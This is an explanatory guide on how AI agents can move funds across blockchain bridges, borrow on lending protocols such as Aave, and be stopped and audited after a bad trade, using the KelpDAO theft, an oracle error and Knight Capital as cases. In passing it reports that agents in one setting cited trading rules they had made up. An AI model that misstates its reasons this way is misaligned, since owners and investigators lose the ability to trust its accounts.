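A language model can help find these settings on an unfamiliar bridge. Ahmadvand and colleagues gave one the contract addresses of eight bridges that were later attacked, and it identified the weakness in all eight from their state before the attacks. The model had to cite a recorded reading for every fact, and an ordinary program assigned the scores. An owner who uses a model for this should likewise require a recorded reading for every fact and leave the scoring to an ordinary program.

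LayerZero's own verifier no longer serves as the only required verifier for any application. An application can still rely solely on a different verifier, so the check remains necessary.

The owner should cap the amount the agent can have in transit at once. If the cap is $500, an agent that has sent $500 can't start another transfer until the first one arrives or comes back. The owner should also cap the total value of bridged copies the agent holds, because those remain at risk after they arrive.

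The agent should send a small test transfer before moving the full amount. A $5 transfer can reveal a wrong address, an unexpected token or a lack of funds for fees on the destination blockchain. It doesn't show whether the bridge's verifiers would catch a forged message, since Unichain had sent 307 messages before the forged one. The agent should use the same bridge for the full amount, because a routing service may choose a different one for a larger transfer.

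A bridge should wait until a deposit is final before creating copies, because a blockchain can sometimes replace its most recent blocks and erase the deposit. Any copies already created would then have nothing backing them. Kelp's route waited for 42 Unichain blocks, or about 42 seconds, which Hypernative considers too short. A longer wait wouldn't have stopped the theft, because the corrupted nodes reported the fake deposit as confirmed. The agent should also wait for the receiving transaction to become final before using the money as collateral.

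### When a transfer is pending

During a transfer, the money is missing from both of the agent's wallets. The agent may send more if it treats the money as lost, or try to spend money it doesn't have if it treats the transfer as complete. It therefore needs to record a separate "in transit" balance and save the deposit transaction's identifier outside the conversation.

Suppose the agent has 0.5 ether on Ethereum and deposits 0.2 into a bridge. Thirty seconds later, it asks a tracking service about the transfer and gets the reply "not found". LI.FI's *Status Tracking*, the documentation for a service that finds routes across bridges, describes this as normal for the first minute or two. But the agent takes it as a failure and deposits another 0.2 ether. Both transfers go through, so the agent ends up with 0.4 ether on the second blockchain and less than 0.1 on Ethereum after fees. If the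 bridge had shut down before either transfer arrived, the owner would have had 0.4 ether ($1,000) stuck instead of 0.2 ($500).

The bridge would normally accept the second deposit. Its protection against repeats only stops anyone from using the same message twice, and these are two real deposits with different message numbers.

Before sending again, the agent should look up the original deposit on the first blockchain. If the deposit succeeded, the agent should wait. If the transaction failed, only the network fee left the wallet, and the agent can safely start again. If the network hasn't processed the transaction, the agent can resubmit the same signed transaction, because its sequence number works only once. Signing a new transaction with the next number could create a second deposit.

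A cap on money in transit would also block the duplicate transfer, but only if the program enforcing it keeps counting the first one. LI.FI's *Status Recovery* advises recording a transfer as unresolved after a timeout, not as failed. It also recommends using the time estimate for the specific route, since some bridges are much slower than others.

Tracking services use different status terms, and several are easy to misread. In Cosmos' *Multi-chain realtime transaction and packet tracking*, "abandoned" means the tracker stopped after 30 minutes without progress. Swing's *Checking a Transaction's Status* includes statuses for transfers that need another step from the user.

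| Status | What it means | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | The tracker hasn't seen the deposit | Look for it on the first blockchain |
| Pending | The transfer is still under way | Wait, and keep counting the money as in transit |
| Abandoned | The tracker has stopped checking | Check both blockchains directly |
| Claim required | The money is available after one more transaction | Claim it, subject to the usual checks before signing |
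| Refund required | The money is stuck at the bridge | Request a refund and alert the owner |
| Partial | The result differs from the request | Check which token arrived, and how much |
| Refunded | The bridge has returned the money | Confirm the balance before trying again |

"Partial" is particularly unclear because one LI.FI page uses it when a transfer is incomplete and another uses it when a different token is delivered. The agent should therefore rely on the wallet's balance.

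LI.FI's *Can a transfer result in stuck or lost funds* explains that delayed transfers normally complete, return the money or clearly fail, but that software bugs, blockchain problems or a wrong address can cause a permanent loss. If a transfer takes much longer than estimated, the agent should stop using that bridge and alert the owner, who can decide whether to contact the operator or write off the money.

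The research literature appears to contain no documented case of an AI agent losing money on a bridge through its own mistake. Algithami warns that bridges concentrate risk for agents but doesn't describe such a loss. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that agents handle bridges well, because a duplicate transfer looks like two ordinary deposits on a blockchain, and an owner who gets the money back has little reason to report it.

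## Supplying collateral and borrowing from a lending protocol

Once the ether arrives on the second blockchain, the agent can deposit it in a lending protocol and borrow against it. The loan may stay open for months, and it can become unsafe even if the agent does nothing. The agent therefore has to keep watching prices, interest and the protocol's rules until it repays the debt.

### Health factor and liquidation

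Suppose the agent deposits 10 ether at $2,500 each and borrows 15,000 USDC. Five terms describe its position:

- **Loan-to-value ratio (LTV)** is the debt divided by the value of the collateral, here $15,000/$25,000 = 60%. The protocol sets a maximum LTV for new borrowing against each asset.
- **Liquidation threshold** is the LTV above which others may liquidate the position. It is higher than the maximum for new borrowing, which leaves a small margin. Spark's *Health Factor* puts the threshold at around 83% for WETH, a token form of ether that lending protocols use.
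- **Health factor** measures how far the position is from that threshold. Liquidation becomes possible when it drops below 1.
- **Price oracle** is the service that supplies the smart contracts with prices.
- **Utilization** is the share of a pool's deposits that borrowers have taken out. At 92%, the pool can pay out only the remaining 8%.

Aave's *Health Factor* gives the formula, which for this loan works out as

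$$H = \frac{\text{collateral} \times \text{threshold}}{\text{debt}} = \frac{\$25{,}000 \times 0.83}{\$15{,}000} \approx 1.38$$

The health factor reaches 1 when ether falls to $15,000/(10 × 0.83) ≈ $1,807, a drop of 28%.

Below that price, anyone can act as a liquidator, repaying up to half the debt and taking ether of the same value plus a bonus. If ether is at $1,800 and the bonus is 5%, a liquidator who repays $7,500 receives $7,875 of ether. The owner gives up about 4.4 of the 10 ether, for a net loss of $375. If ether falls to about $1,717, the health factor reaches 0.95 and a liquidator can repay the whole debt. At Aave, if the debt or the collateral is worth less than $2,000, a liquidator can repay the whole debt as soon as the health factor drops below 1.

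Liquidators compete to be first, as Alqithami points out, so the agent shouldn't expect a grace period.

Interest also lowers the health factor by adding to the debt. The interest rate rises slowly as utilization approaches a target, and steeply above it. *Risk Stewards* (2026), a proposal by LlamaRisk, which advises Aave on risk, lists normal settings under which borrowing ether on the Arbitrum network costs 2.5% a year at the target and 10.5% at full utilization.

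### How looping multiplies a small price move

Looping means using borrowed money to buy more collateral, then borrowing against that too. Traders often do this with tokens such as rsETH, which earn staking rewards. If the rewards exceed the cost of borrowing ether, each round adds to the profit.

ACI (2025), in *Add WETH to the rsETH LST E-Mode on Aave Core Instance*, proposed letting rsETH holders borrow ether up to an LTV of 93%, with a liquidation threshold of 95%. Someone who starts with $1,000 of rsETH can borrow $930, buy more rsETH, borrow another $865, and so on. With a maximum LTV of *m*, total exposure approaches

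$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} = \frac{1}{0.07} \approx 14.3$$

times the starting capital. The trader ends up with about $14,286 of rsETH and a debt of $13,286. The health factor is 0.95/0.93 ≈ 1.02, so a 2.1% fall in rsETH triggers liquidation. That fall costs about $300, or 30% of the original $1,000.

Only a fall relative to ether counts, since the debt is in ether. If both prices halve, the health factor stays the same.

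Chaos Labs (2026), another of Aave's risk advisers, reported that health factors for osETH, a similar token, clustered around 1.02, and described such thin margins as typical for these markets. The reviewers of the rsETH proposal noted that rsETH had deviated from its expected value by at most 0.4% in the previous year, so a margin of 2.1% looked comfortable. Their comments cover liquidity, redemptions and past prices, but not the bridge's reliance on a single verifier, a weakness that a year of steady prices couldn't have revealed.

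A loop can also fail without any price move. If staking earns 2.5% a year and the loan costs 10.5%, the debt grows about 8% a year faster than the collateral. A loop that starts at the maximum LTV then uses up its margin in a little over three months.

The owner's checking layer may not detect a loop, because each deposit, loan and swap in it is ordinary and may be within its cap. Before allowing another loan, the layer has to calculate the ratio of total exposure to the owner's own capital. An owner who hasn't chosen looping should block it.

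### What happened at Aave after the KelpDAO theft

In April 2026, an attacker took 116,500 rsETH from KelpDAO's bridge and used most of it as collateral for loans, which avoided the need to sell it. According to Aave's incident report, the attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH on Ethereum and Arbitrum and borrowed ether and staked ether worth about $193 million (around $195 million according to Crypto Valley Journal). Aave's contracts accepted the deposits because the tokens were genuine and the oracle still reported the old price. The contracts didn't check whether copies of rsETH on other networks were still backed, and the theft had removed that backing.

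At about 19:00 UTC, 85 minutes after the theft, a group with emergency powers began freezing rsETH in all of Aave's markets. The freeze blocked new deposits and loans but allowed repayments and liquidations. It came too late to stop the attacker from borrowing.

Lenders then rushed to withdraw, fearing they would share the loss. More than $6 billion left within hours, Crypto Valley Journal reports. Delphi Digital found that the markets for ether and the stablecoins USDC, USDT and DAI reached 100% utilization. By April 20, the ether pools on five networks each held less than $20 in available funds.

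Lenders couldn't withdraw their money because the pools were empty, even if they had never owned rsETH. Aave's *Withdraw* explains that lenders can withdraw only while the pool has enough unborrowed money. Each repayment freed some money, but a commenter on Aave's report pointed out that traders with bots could take it before ordinary lenders.

Some lenders who could not withdraw their deposits sold their deposit receipts at a discount. Others borrowed a different stablecoin against their deposits, which added about $300 million of loans against USDT in 24 hours. An agent might find the borrowing option by itself, since every step is a normal transaction. Borrowing gets money out but leaves the owner with a new debt and a new liquidation risk, so the agent should ask the owner first.

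Aave also cut the borrowing rate for ether at full utilization, to 3% on four other networks and later to 5% on its main Ethereum market. This kept interest from pushing looped positions into liquidation. But a high rate normally returns money to lenders by pushing borrowers to repay, and the cut weakened that incentive.

### The final loss and the recovery

On April 20, Aave estimated its possible bad debt, meaning loans that the collateral could no longer cover. If all rsETH holders shared the shortfall, each token would lose about 15% of its value and Aave would have $123.7 million of bad debt. If only the copies of rsETH on networks other than Ethereum lost value, they would fall by 74% and the bad debt would reach $230.1 million. In the second case, the risk to ether lenders would depend on the network, with a shortfall of 71% of the pool on Mantle and none on Ethereum.

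Contributors eventually filled the gap. ForkLog reports that a joint recovery effort called DeFi United had attracted over $320 million by early May. The largest contribution was 30,766 ether that the Arbitrum network had frozen after the theft. A New York court temporarily blocked the transfer of this ether. A later proposal to Arbitrum's voters, *[Constitutional] AIP*, set out how to send it to Aave under a court order.

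On May 6, Aave's voters had the rsETH oracle price changed temporarily so the protocol could liquidate the attacker's remaining positions, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). About five weeks after the theft, Kelp sent the final 20,373 rsETH needed to restore the token's backing. ForkLog's *Kelp Restores Full Collateral for rsETH Token* puts the bad debt at $190 million, roughly what the attacker had borrowed.

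Aave's net cost is harder to establish. Value the Markets' *Aave's 25,000 ETH Contribution to Restore Kelp DAO's rsETH Backing* lists a planned donation of 25,000 ether from Aave, worth about $58 million at the time, and a proposed loan of 30,000 ether from Mantle. Both were plans made before the recovery was complete, and the loan would have to be repaid. Restoring the backing didn't undo the losses of lenders who had sold at a discount during the panic.

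### Why a healthy position can be unable to leave

If the ether pool is fully utilized, the agent with 10 ether and a health factor of 1.38 can't withdraw ether to sell for USDC, even though its loan is healthy. It can still repay its USDC debt if it has USDC elsewhere. If the price of ether then falls 28%, the agent may face liquidation while it owns plenty of collateral that it can't withdraw.

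Automatic exit tools can also fail when a lending pool is short of available funds. Many use a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. The tool repays the debt with the flash loan, withdraws the collateral, sells it and repays the flash loan. CodeHawks' *Stratax Contracts* (2026), an audit of one such tool, found that the whole transaction fails if the pool can't release enough collateral, leaving the position stuck until utilization drops. The audit rated this unlikely because Aave's large pools usually have ample funds available, but the same kind of pool ran out two months later.

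Liquidations also slow down, because a liquidator who would normally receive ether instead gets a claim on the empty pool, which is less attractive. The delay may give a borrower more time, but the agent can't count on it, and slow liquidations increase the risk of bad debt for lenders.

Withdrawals from a pool can also be blocked without a theft. In *All assets on Gnosis V3 stuck when holding USDC*, a forum discussion about an Aave market that was closing, users said they could not withdraw because one borrower with about $750,000 of debt kept the USDC pool fully lent out. The trapped amounts were much smaller than that debt, but the pool would recover only when the borrower repaid or was liquidated.

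### When the oracle is wrong

On March 10, 2026, an oracle error caused liquidations at Aave even though market prices hadn't fallen. The error affected wstETH, a token for staked ether whose exchange rate rises as it earns rewards. Aave caps how fast that rate can grow so that an attacker can't inflate it and borrow against value that doesn't exist. The cap is calculated by taking a past exchange rate and adding the maximum growth allowed since then.

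Chaos Labs, which operated the oracle, reports in *Post-Mortem* that an update was supposed to raise the starting rate from about 1.157 to 1.228, the correct rate seven days earlier. A safety rule limited the increase to 3%, so the rate rose only to 1.192, but the update still changed the date to seven days earlier. The resulting cap of about 1.194 was well below the true rate, so Aave valued wstETH 2.85% too low.

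A wrong price exposed looped positions with a health factor below about 1.029 to liquidation. Liquidations covered 10,938 wstETH across 34 accounts, and liquidators gained about 499 ether from bonuses and the price error. Aave recovered about 141 ether of this and planned to compensate the borrowers.

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a reply in the same forum thread, says this was the first update from a new automated program for changing Aave's risk settings. LlamaRisk noted that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have caught the mistake. An owner's agent couldn't have run that trial before the update appeared, so its only reliable protection was a larger margin. With wstETH as collateral, a health factor of 1.38 would have fallen to 1.34.

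After the KelpDAO theft, the oracle could keep reporting the old rsETH price while the token's backing was uncertain, so a health factor based on that price could overstate how well the collateral covered the loan.

### Choosing a health-factor floor

Aave says that no health factor is universally safe. One way to compare levels is to estimate the chance of liquidation over a chosen period from past volatility, as *DeFi Liquidation Risk Modeling Using Geometric Brownian Motion* (2025) proposes. If the logarithm of the price moves randomly and has no trend, a standard approximation is

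$$P \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln H}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

Here *H* is the health factor, *σ* is annual volatility, *T* is the period in years and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes volatility of 70%, a stablecoin debt and no action by the agent.

| Health factor | Price fall that triggers liquidation | Chance within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 36% |
| 1.38 | 28% | 11% |
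| 1.5 | 33% | 4% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 0.06% |

These percentages understate the risk from crashes, because real prices can jump. In the crash of October 2025, ether fell around 20% within 30 minutes and some oracle feeds behaved irregularly, according to *[ARFC] Deprecation of Low Demand Volatile Assets on Aave V3 Instances*. The formula gives such a fall a probability of almost zero, but it would have been enough to liquidate a position with a health factor of 1.25.

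For ether collateral and a stablecoin debt, a cautious owner might open the loan at a health factor of 2.0 and have a program start repaying at 1.7. At 1.7, ether's price can fall about 41% before the loan faces liquidation, which leaves time for a failed transaction or a sleeping owner. In the worked example, where the health factor is 1.38, the owner would need to repay about $2,800 to reach 1.7. The program should read the health factor from the protocol and act on it without waiting for the model, since in tests by Barton and colleagues, agents that calculated their distance from liquidation weren't any safer.

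### Keeping money ready to repay

If ether drops 20% to $2,000, the example's health factor falls to 1.11. To raise it to 1.5, the agent can repay about $3,900 or deposit another $7,100 of ether. Repaying takes much less money and still works if the protocol has frozen new deposits of the collateral.

The reserve for emergency repayments should be held in the borrowed currency, in a wallet on the same blockchain as the loan, with some of that blockchain's own currency for fees. USDC deposited in a lending pool earns interest, but the agent may be unable to withdraw it in an emergency. A reserve on another blockchain depends on a bridge that may be slow or paused. The owner should also check that the signing rules allow the repayment and any token approval it needs.

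### Limits on collateral and alerts on rule changes

A cap on each collateral asset limits the loss if that asset fails. Staked-ether tokens such as rsETH, osETH and wstETH should share one cap. The agent's owner might allow $2,000 in ordinary ether but only $200 in a token that depends on a bridge, and nothing in a token the agent can't sell without moving its price.

The agent should also check how much money is available in a pool before depositing, to avoid pools that are nearly empty. But even a large pool can run out within hours, as the KelpDAO aftermath showed.

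Protocol rules can change after the agent has borrowed. In November 2026, LlamaRisk proposed freezing several assets on Aave's main market, including rsETH and osETH. Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026) reports that these assets backed $1.03 billion of debt. Existing loans would stay open, but LlamaRisk might later propose lower liquidation thresholds or higher interest rates to encourage borrowers to leave.

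| Change | Effect on an open loan | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum LTV cut to zero | No new borrowing against the asset | Stop any plan that depends on another loan |
| Asset frozen | No further deposits of it | Rely on repayment, not extra collateral |
| Liquidation threshold lowered | The health factor falls without a price move | Repay before the change takes effect |
| Interest rates raised | The debt grows faster | Recalculate how long the margin will last |
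| Oracle replaced or adjusted | The collateral's value may change at once | Pause borrowing and alert the owner |

In the example, cutting the threshold from 83% to 60% would lower the health factor to exactly 1, even with ether still at $2,500. The agent should watch governance proposals for early warning and also confirm the current settings in the contracts, because automated programs and emergency groups can make some changes without a new vote. Morpho, another lending protocol, permanently fixes each market's liquidation limit, which removes the risk of a threshold change, but its borrowers still depend on the oracle.

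### When data sources disagree

The protocol liquidates based on its own oracle's price, even if every exchange shows a higher one. But when the market price is lower than the oracle's, the oracle may be out of date. The agent should therefore calculate the health factor with both prices and act on the lower result.

If the two prices differ by more than a preset amount, perhaps 1% for staked ether, the agent should stop borrowing, stop withdrawing collateral and alert the owner. If the lower health factor is below the floor, it should repay from its reserve. Repaying on a false alarm costs little because the agent can borrow again later, but selling collateral on one may lock in a loss, so a sale should require a second independent source or the owner's approval.

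If the agent can't get a current price, it should treat the health factor as unknown, because reusing the last good reading could hide a crash.

### Tests of agents that manage loans

There is little research on language models in this role. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, Li (2026) gave borrowers run by three small open models a choice of three actions: borrow to buy more collateral, sell collateral to repay, or do nothing. Each of the 24 simulated markets had 15 borrowers and ran for 15 rounds. In half of the markets, all borrowers saw the actions in the same order.

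Markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than markets that listed repayment first, although the order carried no information about which choice was better. None of the markets had a liquidation, but when Li applied the same price shock to the final accounts, losses averaged $630 per market with borrowing first and $151 with repayment first. The protocol's borrowing cap didn't cancel the effect, because it blocks new loans without forcing repayment of existing ones.

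Llama 3.1 8B bought 86% of the tokens purchased on credit, while Qwen 2.5 7B never traded. Larger current models may be less sensitive to the order of a list. An owner can test an agent for this sensitivity by running the same decision several times with the options shuffled.

In *From Risk to Rescue*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2026) tested an agent built to prevent liquidations. It estimates the time until liquidation with a statistical model, simulates possible responses and carries one out. On 4,882 high-risk user profiles in an Aave simulator, it prevented some liquidations that fixed rules didn't and never made a position worse. This result is encouraging for automated loan management, but it isn't evidence that a language model would choose responses as well.

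No published test appears to cover a language-model agent managing a real loan through a crash or a blocked withdrawal. An owner can simulate both on a private copy of the blockchain, first cutting the oracle price 20% to mimic a crash, then emptying the pool to block withdrawals. A well-built agent should repay from its reserve and report that the collateral is stuck, without repeatedly trying to withdraw it or taking out another loan to get out of the position.

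## Stopping the agent and reconstructing what happened

An owner who notices a bad trade has to stop the agent before it makes another, then find out what caused the first one. Closing the agent's app may not be enough, because the agent may run on a server or on a schedule. The owner should cut off its access at the venue and in the wallet, in this order:

1. **Block new orders.** Setting the agent's cap to zero at Coinbase pauses its orders, and Robinhood (2026) lets customers disconnect an outside agent with one tap. The Coinbase cap still lets the agent close positions and move money between portfolios. If an attacker may be in control, the owner should revoke access immediately and cancel orders afterwards.
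2. **Cancel open orders.** The owner should do this in the venue's own app instead of asking the agent. A stop-loss order may still be protecting a position, so the owner should consider it separately.
3. **Revoke logins and keys.** At Coinbase, the owner revokes an OAuth login under "Connections" in the security settings and deletes an API key in the developer portal.
4. **Withdraw token approvals.** Revoking an exchange login has no effect on a blockchain wallet. The owner has to cancel each approval on the blockchain where the agent granted it. If someone else may have the wallet's private key, the owner should move the assets to a new wallet first.
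5. **Decide what to do with open positions.** This usually takes more thought than the other steps, and rushing it can be expensive.

Professional brokers can block and cancel orders with a single control called a kill switch. *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012), from the futures industry association FIA, recommends one that disables a platform's trading and cancels all its resting orders. If a venue has no such control, the agent's owner should write down the steps for doing both and rehearse them with a small order.

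Blocking an agent doesn't cancel the orders it has already sent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release version for employees testing the built-in agent, states this for orders Robinhood has received. Cancellation can also be slow. Robinhood doesn't process requests to cancel pending fractional-share orders during a trading halt, according to its *Cancel or replace an order*.

### Why deleting a chat or skill doesn't revoke access

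Coinbase warns owners that deleting a skill, which contains instructions for the agent, or clearing a chat does not revoke access. The exchange still accepts the agent's login or key, and another session or program can use it.

Scheduled tasks can also keep running after a conversation ends. Robinhood's employee agreement describes automations that run as often as every minute and can continue trading without approval until the owner pauses or deletes them.

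Some owners connect their agent to a broker through another company that stores their login tokens. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes a disconnect button that deletes the stored tokens but revokes access at the broker only where Robinhood supports it, so the owner should also check the broker's own list of connections. A simple test is to ask the agent to read a balance, which should fail.

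Deleting the chat can also destroy the only copy of the owner's instruction, which the owner may need later to explain the trade.

### Why selling everything at once can add to the loss

Suppose the agent has bought $20,000 of a rarely traded token. The only buyer is a liquidity pool that holds $100,000 of the token and $100,000 of USDC, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Ignoring fees, selling everything at once brings in

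$$\$100{,}000 \times \frac{20{,}000}{100{,}000 + 20{,}000} \approx \$16{,}667$$

The owner loses $3,333 to price impact. Selling in four equal parts, and waiting between sales for other traders to restore the price, would bring in about $19,048 and lose $952. But the price could fall during the wait, and an average fall of about one eighth would cancel the benefit.

The owner should deal first with loans and leveraged positions, because those can be liquidated. Stopping the agent may also have stopped the program that monitored them, so the owner has to manage them directly or keep a separate repayment program running. If two positions offset each other, closing only one may increase the risk. Holdings bought without borrowed money can usually wait until the owner has checked the market.

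### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million because its staff didn't stop a faulty system quickly enough. The system was an ordinary program that routed orders to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

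Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to the function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. When customer orders reached the missed server on August 1, 2012, the old function kept sending new orders even after it had filled the originals.

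In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, where it had sold more shares than it owned. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million penalty.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't review them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced that limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

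Staff then tried to fix the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They had no procedure for deciding this, and might otherwise have stopped the orders much earlier. An agent's owner can set a rule in advance, such as disconnecting the agent whenever the exchange reports a trade that the checking layer didn't approve. Knight had no similar check to compare the orders entering its router with those leaving it.

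Knight's orders also moved prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Selling the unwanted shares just as quickly could have moved prices against Knight again. The SEC doesn't explain how Knight sold them, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from closing the positions.

### Following a loss back to its cause

Suppose an owner told an agent to buy ether, but the agent spent $400 on an obscure token that lost half its value. The exchange's record shows only a valid order. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain an investigator has to reconstruct, from the owner through the agent, skill and tool to the service that carried out the action.

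| Link | Record that shows it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to agent | The instruction and the policy in force | The agent's app and the checking layer |
| Agent to skill | The session log and the skill's version | The agent's app |
| Skill to tool | The full tool call | The agent's app |
| Tool to service | The request the MCP server forwarded | The server's operator |
| Service to market | The order and fills, or the blockchain transaction | The exchange, or anyone who reads the blockchain |

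If the tool call already named the wrong token, the skill, the model or any relay could have caused the error. The owner needs the skill's exact version to check whether its instructions recommended the token.

Robinhood announced that its support team can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. But customers who use outside agents type their instructions into another company's app, so Robinhood may see only the resulting tool calls. The owner should keep a separate copy of the instructions.

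### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well records support this kind of investigation. Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of actions with a fully recovered chain. Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average length of the recovered chains:

$$AC = \frac{|\{s_i \in S : |\hat{\rho}(s_i)| = |\rho(s_i)|\}|}{|S|} \qquad ACD = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s_i \in S}|\hat{\rho}(s_i)|$$

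*S* is the set of actions under review. For each action, *ρ* is the true chain from the service to the owner, and *ρ̂* is the longest unbroken part an investigator can recover, starting at the service.

Suppose an agent made ten trades, each with a chain of five: service, tool, skill, agent and owner. The records recover all five for trades 1 to 6. The other four are incomplete:

| Trade | Recovered | What is missing | Length |
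|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Service, tool, skill, agent | The instruction, because the owner deleted the chat | 4 |
| 8 | Service, tool, skill | Which of two agents used the skill, because both shared a login | 3 |
| 9 | Service, tool | The skill that led to the tool call | 2 |
| 10 | Service | Any tool call that matches the order | 1 |

Attribution completeness is 6/10 = 0.6, and chain depth is (6 × 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 4. Trade 10 is the most worrying, because someone may have copied the API key and placed the order without the agent.

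A chain depth of 4 out of 5 can hide a serious problem. If all ten trades lacked only the owner's instruction, the depth would be 4, but completeness would be zero. Neither measure accounts for the money involved, so the owner should investigate the largest losses first. Both also require knowing the true chain, which is easier in a test than in a real dispute.

### What the paper measured

The paper doesn't measure either quantity on a working system. It reports three sets of tests instead, all using tools its own researchers built.

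A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Weak security can make records unreliable, but these findings don't show how reliable the projects' records are. Many of the findings may also be false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

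The most useful result for trading agents comes from a program that checks and records tool calls before they run. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and had a false positive rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so keeping good records needn't slow an agent much. But the program recorded only part of the chain behind each call, so its logs could still score poorly on attribution completeness.

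To recover missing information from text alone, the researchers also added a hidden statistical pattern to each agent's writing. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. Even a perfectly accurate method would not show who authorized a trade, because it identifies only which agent wrote the text.

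### What to record for each trade

The checking layer should write the record as each trade happens and store it where the agent can't edit it. For the purchase of ether with 500 USDC, the record might contain:

| Item | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Move 5% of my dollars into ether", with the time and login | What the owner asked for |
| Policy version | Version 7, with a cap of $500 per order | Which rules applied |
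| Model and tool versions | The model's exact name, any relay, and fingerprints of the skill and MCP server | Which software was running |
| Data read | A balance of 10,000 USDC and an ether price of $2,500, with sources and times | What information the model received |
| Full tool call | Buy ether, spend 500 USDC, with the client order identifier | What the agent requested |
| Approval | Who approved the order and what the screen displayed, or "not required" | Whether a person agreed to this exact order |
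| Venue response | 0.2 ether filled at $2,500, or the error message | What the exchange did |
| Transaction hash | The unique code of a blockchain transaction, if there was one | Where to find the public record |

One missing item can make a rule impossible to check. If the policy requires approval for orders above $300 but the log doesn't record approvals, the owner can't tell whether this order complied. For this reason, Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a separate result instead of assuming the agent obeyed the rule.

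The log should also include blocked orders, retries and timeouts. An order for $500 looks ordinary unless the log shows that the checking layer had just rejected one for $5,000. The owner should keep the model's explanation but not treat it as proof of the cause, since agents in DX Terminal Pro cited trading rules they had made up.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, someone can edit an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. A hash-chained log gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the later links. A digital signature also lets outsiders verify the log, but signing it after a loss doesn't prove that nobody changed it earlier. The owner should send copies of the latest fingerprint to a separate service, because someone who controls the whole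 log might otherwise rebuild the chain.

An owner can also check the agent's log against the exchange's records by downloading the fills each day and looking for any that the log doesn't contain. PostTrade 360's *FIA's best practices for automated trading risk controls* describes a similar check at professional firms, which compare their logs with drop copies, separate reports of their executed trades.

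These logs reveal the owner's holdings and plans, so the owner should restrict access to them. They should never contain passwords or private keys.

### What a blockchain signature proves

A blockchain record of a signed transfer proves that someone or something used a particular private key to authorize it. If the owner, the agent and a thief all have the same key, their transactions look the same. The signature also doesn't identify the model, the instruction or the false news story that may have led to the trade.

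A valid signature doesn't make the underlying claim true either, as with the forged bridge message in the KelpDAO theft.

Giving each agent a separate, limited key makes investigation easier because the blockchain shows which agent's key authorized a transaction. The owner still needs private logs to tell whether the agent chose the transaction or someone else used its key.

### Signed delegation records

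A signed delegation record can show who authorized an agent, for which tasks and with what limits. If the record names the agent's key, an investigator can connect a blockchain transaction to the owner's permission. Nian and colleagues point out that existing proposals for such records cover only the moment of authorization, so the records don't show which skill the agent later used or what data it read.

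*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, service address, model or software version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behavior. This is much more informative than a wallet address, but the owner has to update it whenever the model or permissions change, because an outdated model name could mislead an investigator.

### Agent registries such as ERC-8004

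*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. An identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a description of its services. A reputation registry collects feedback from customers, and a validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work. Someone investigating a payment can use the identity registry to connect an agent to its registered owner and payment wallet.

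Most registered agents offer investigators little to examine so far. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. The study found no validation registry operating on any of the three.

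An agent's registered owner might not be the one running it. An identity is a transferable token, and some platforms register identities in bulk before distributing them. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909. An investigator therefore needs to know who held the identity at the time of the trade. A commenter in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* noted that the agent's signature doesn't identify its language model, so an operator could change the model and keep the same identity.

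The reputation scores are much less useful. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid reviews left. Submitting a review typically cost less than six cents.

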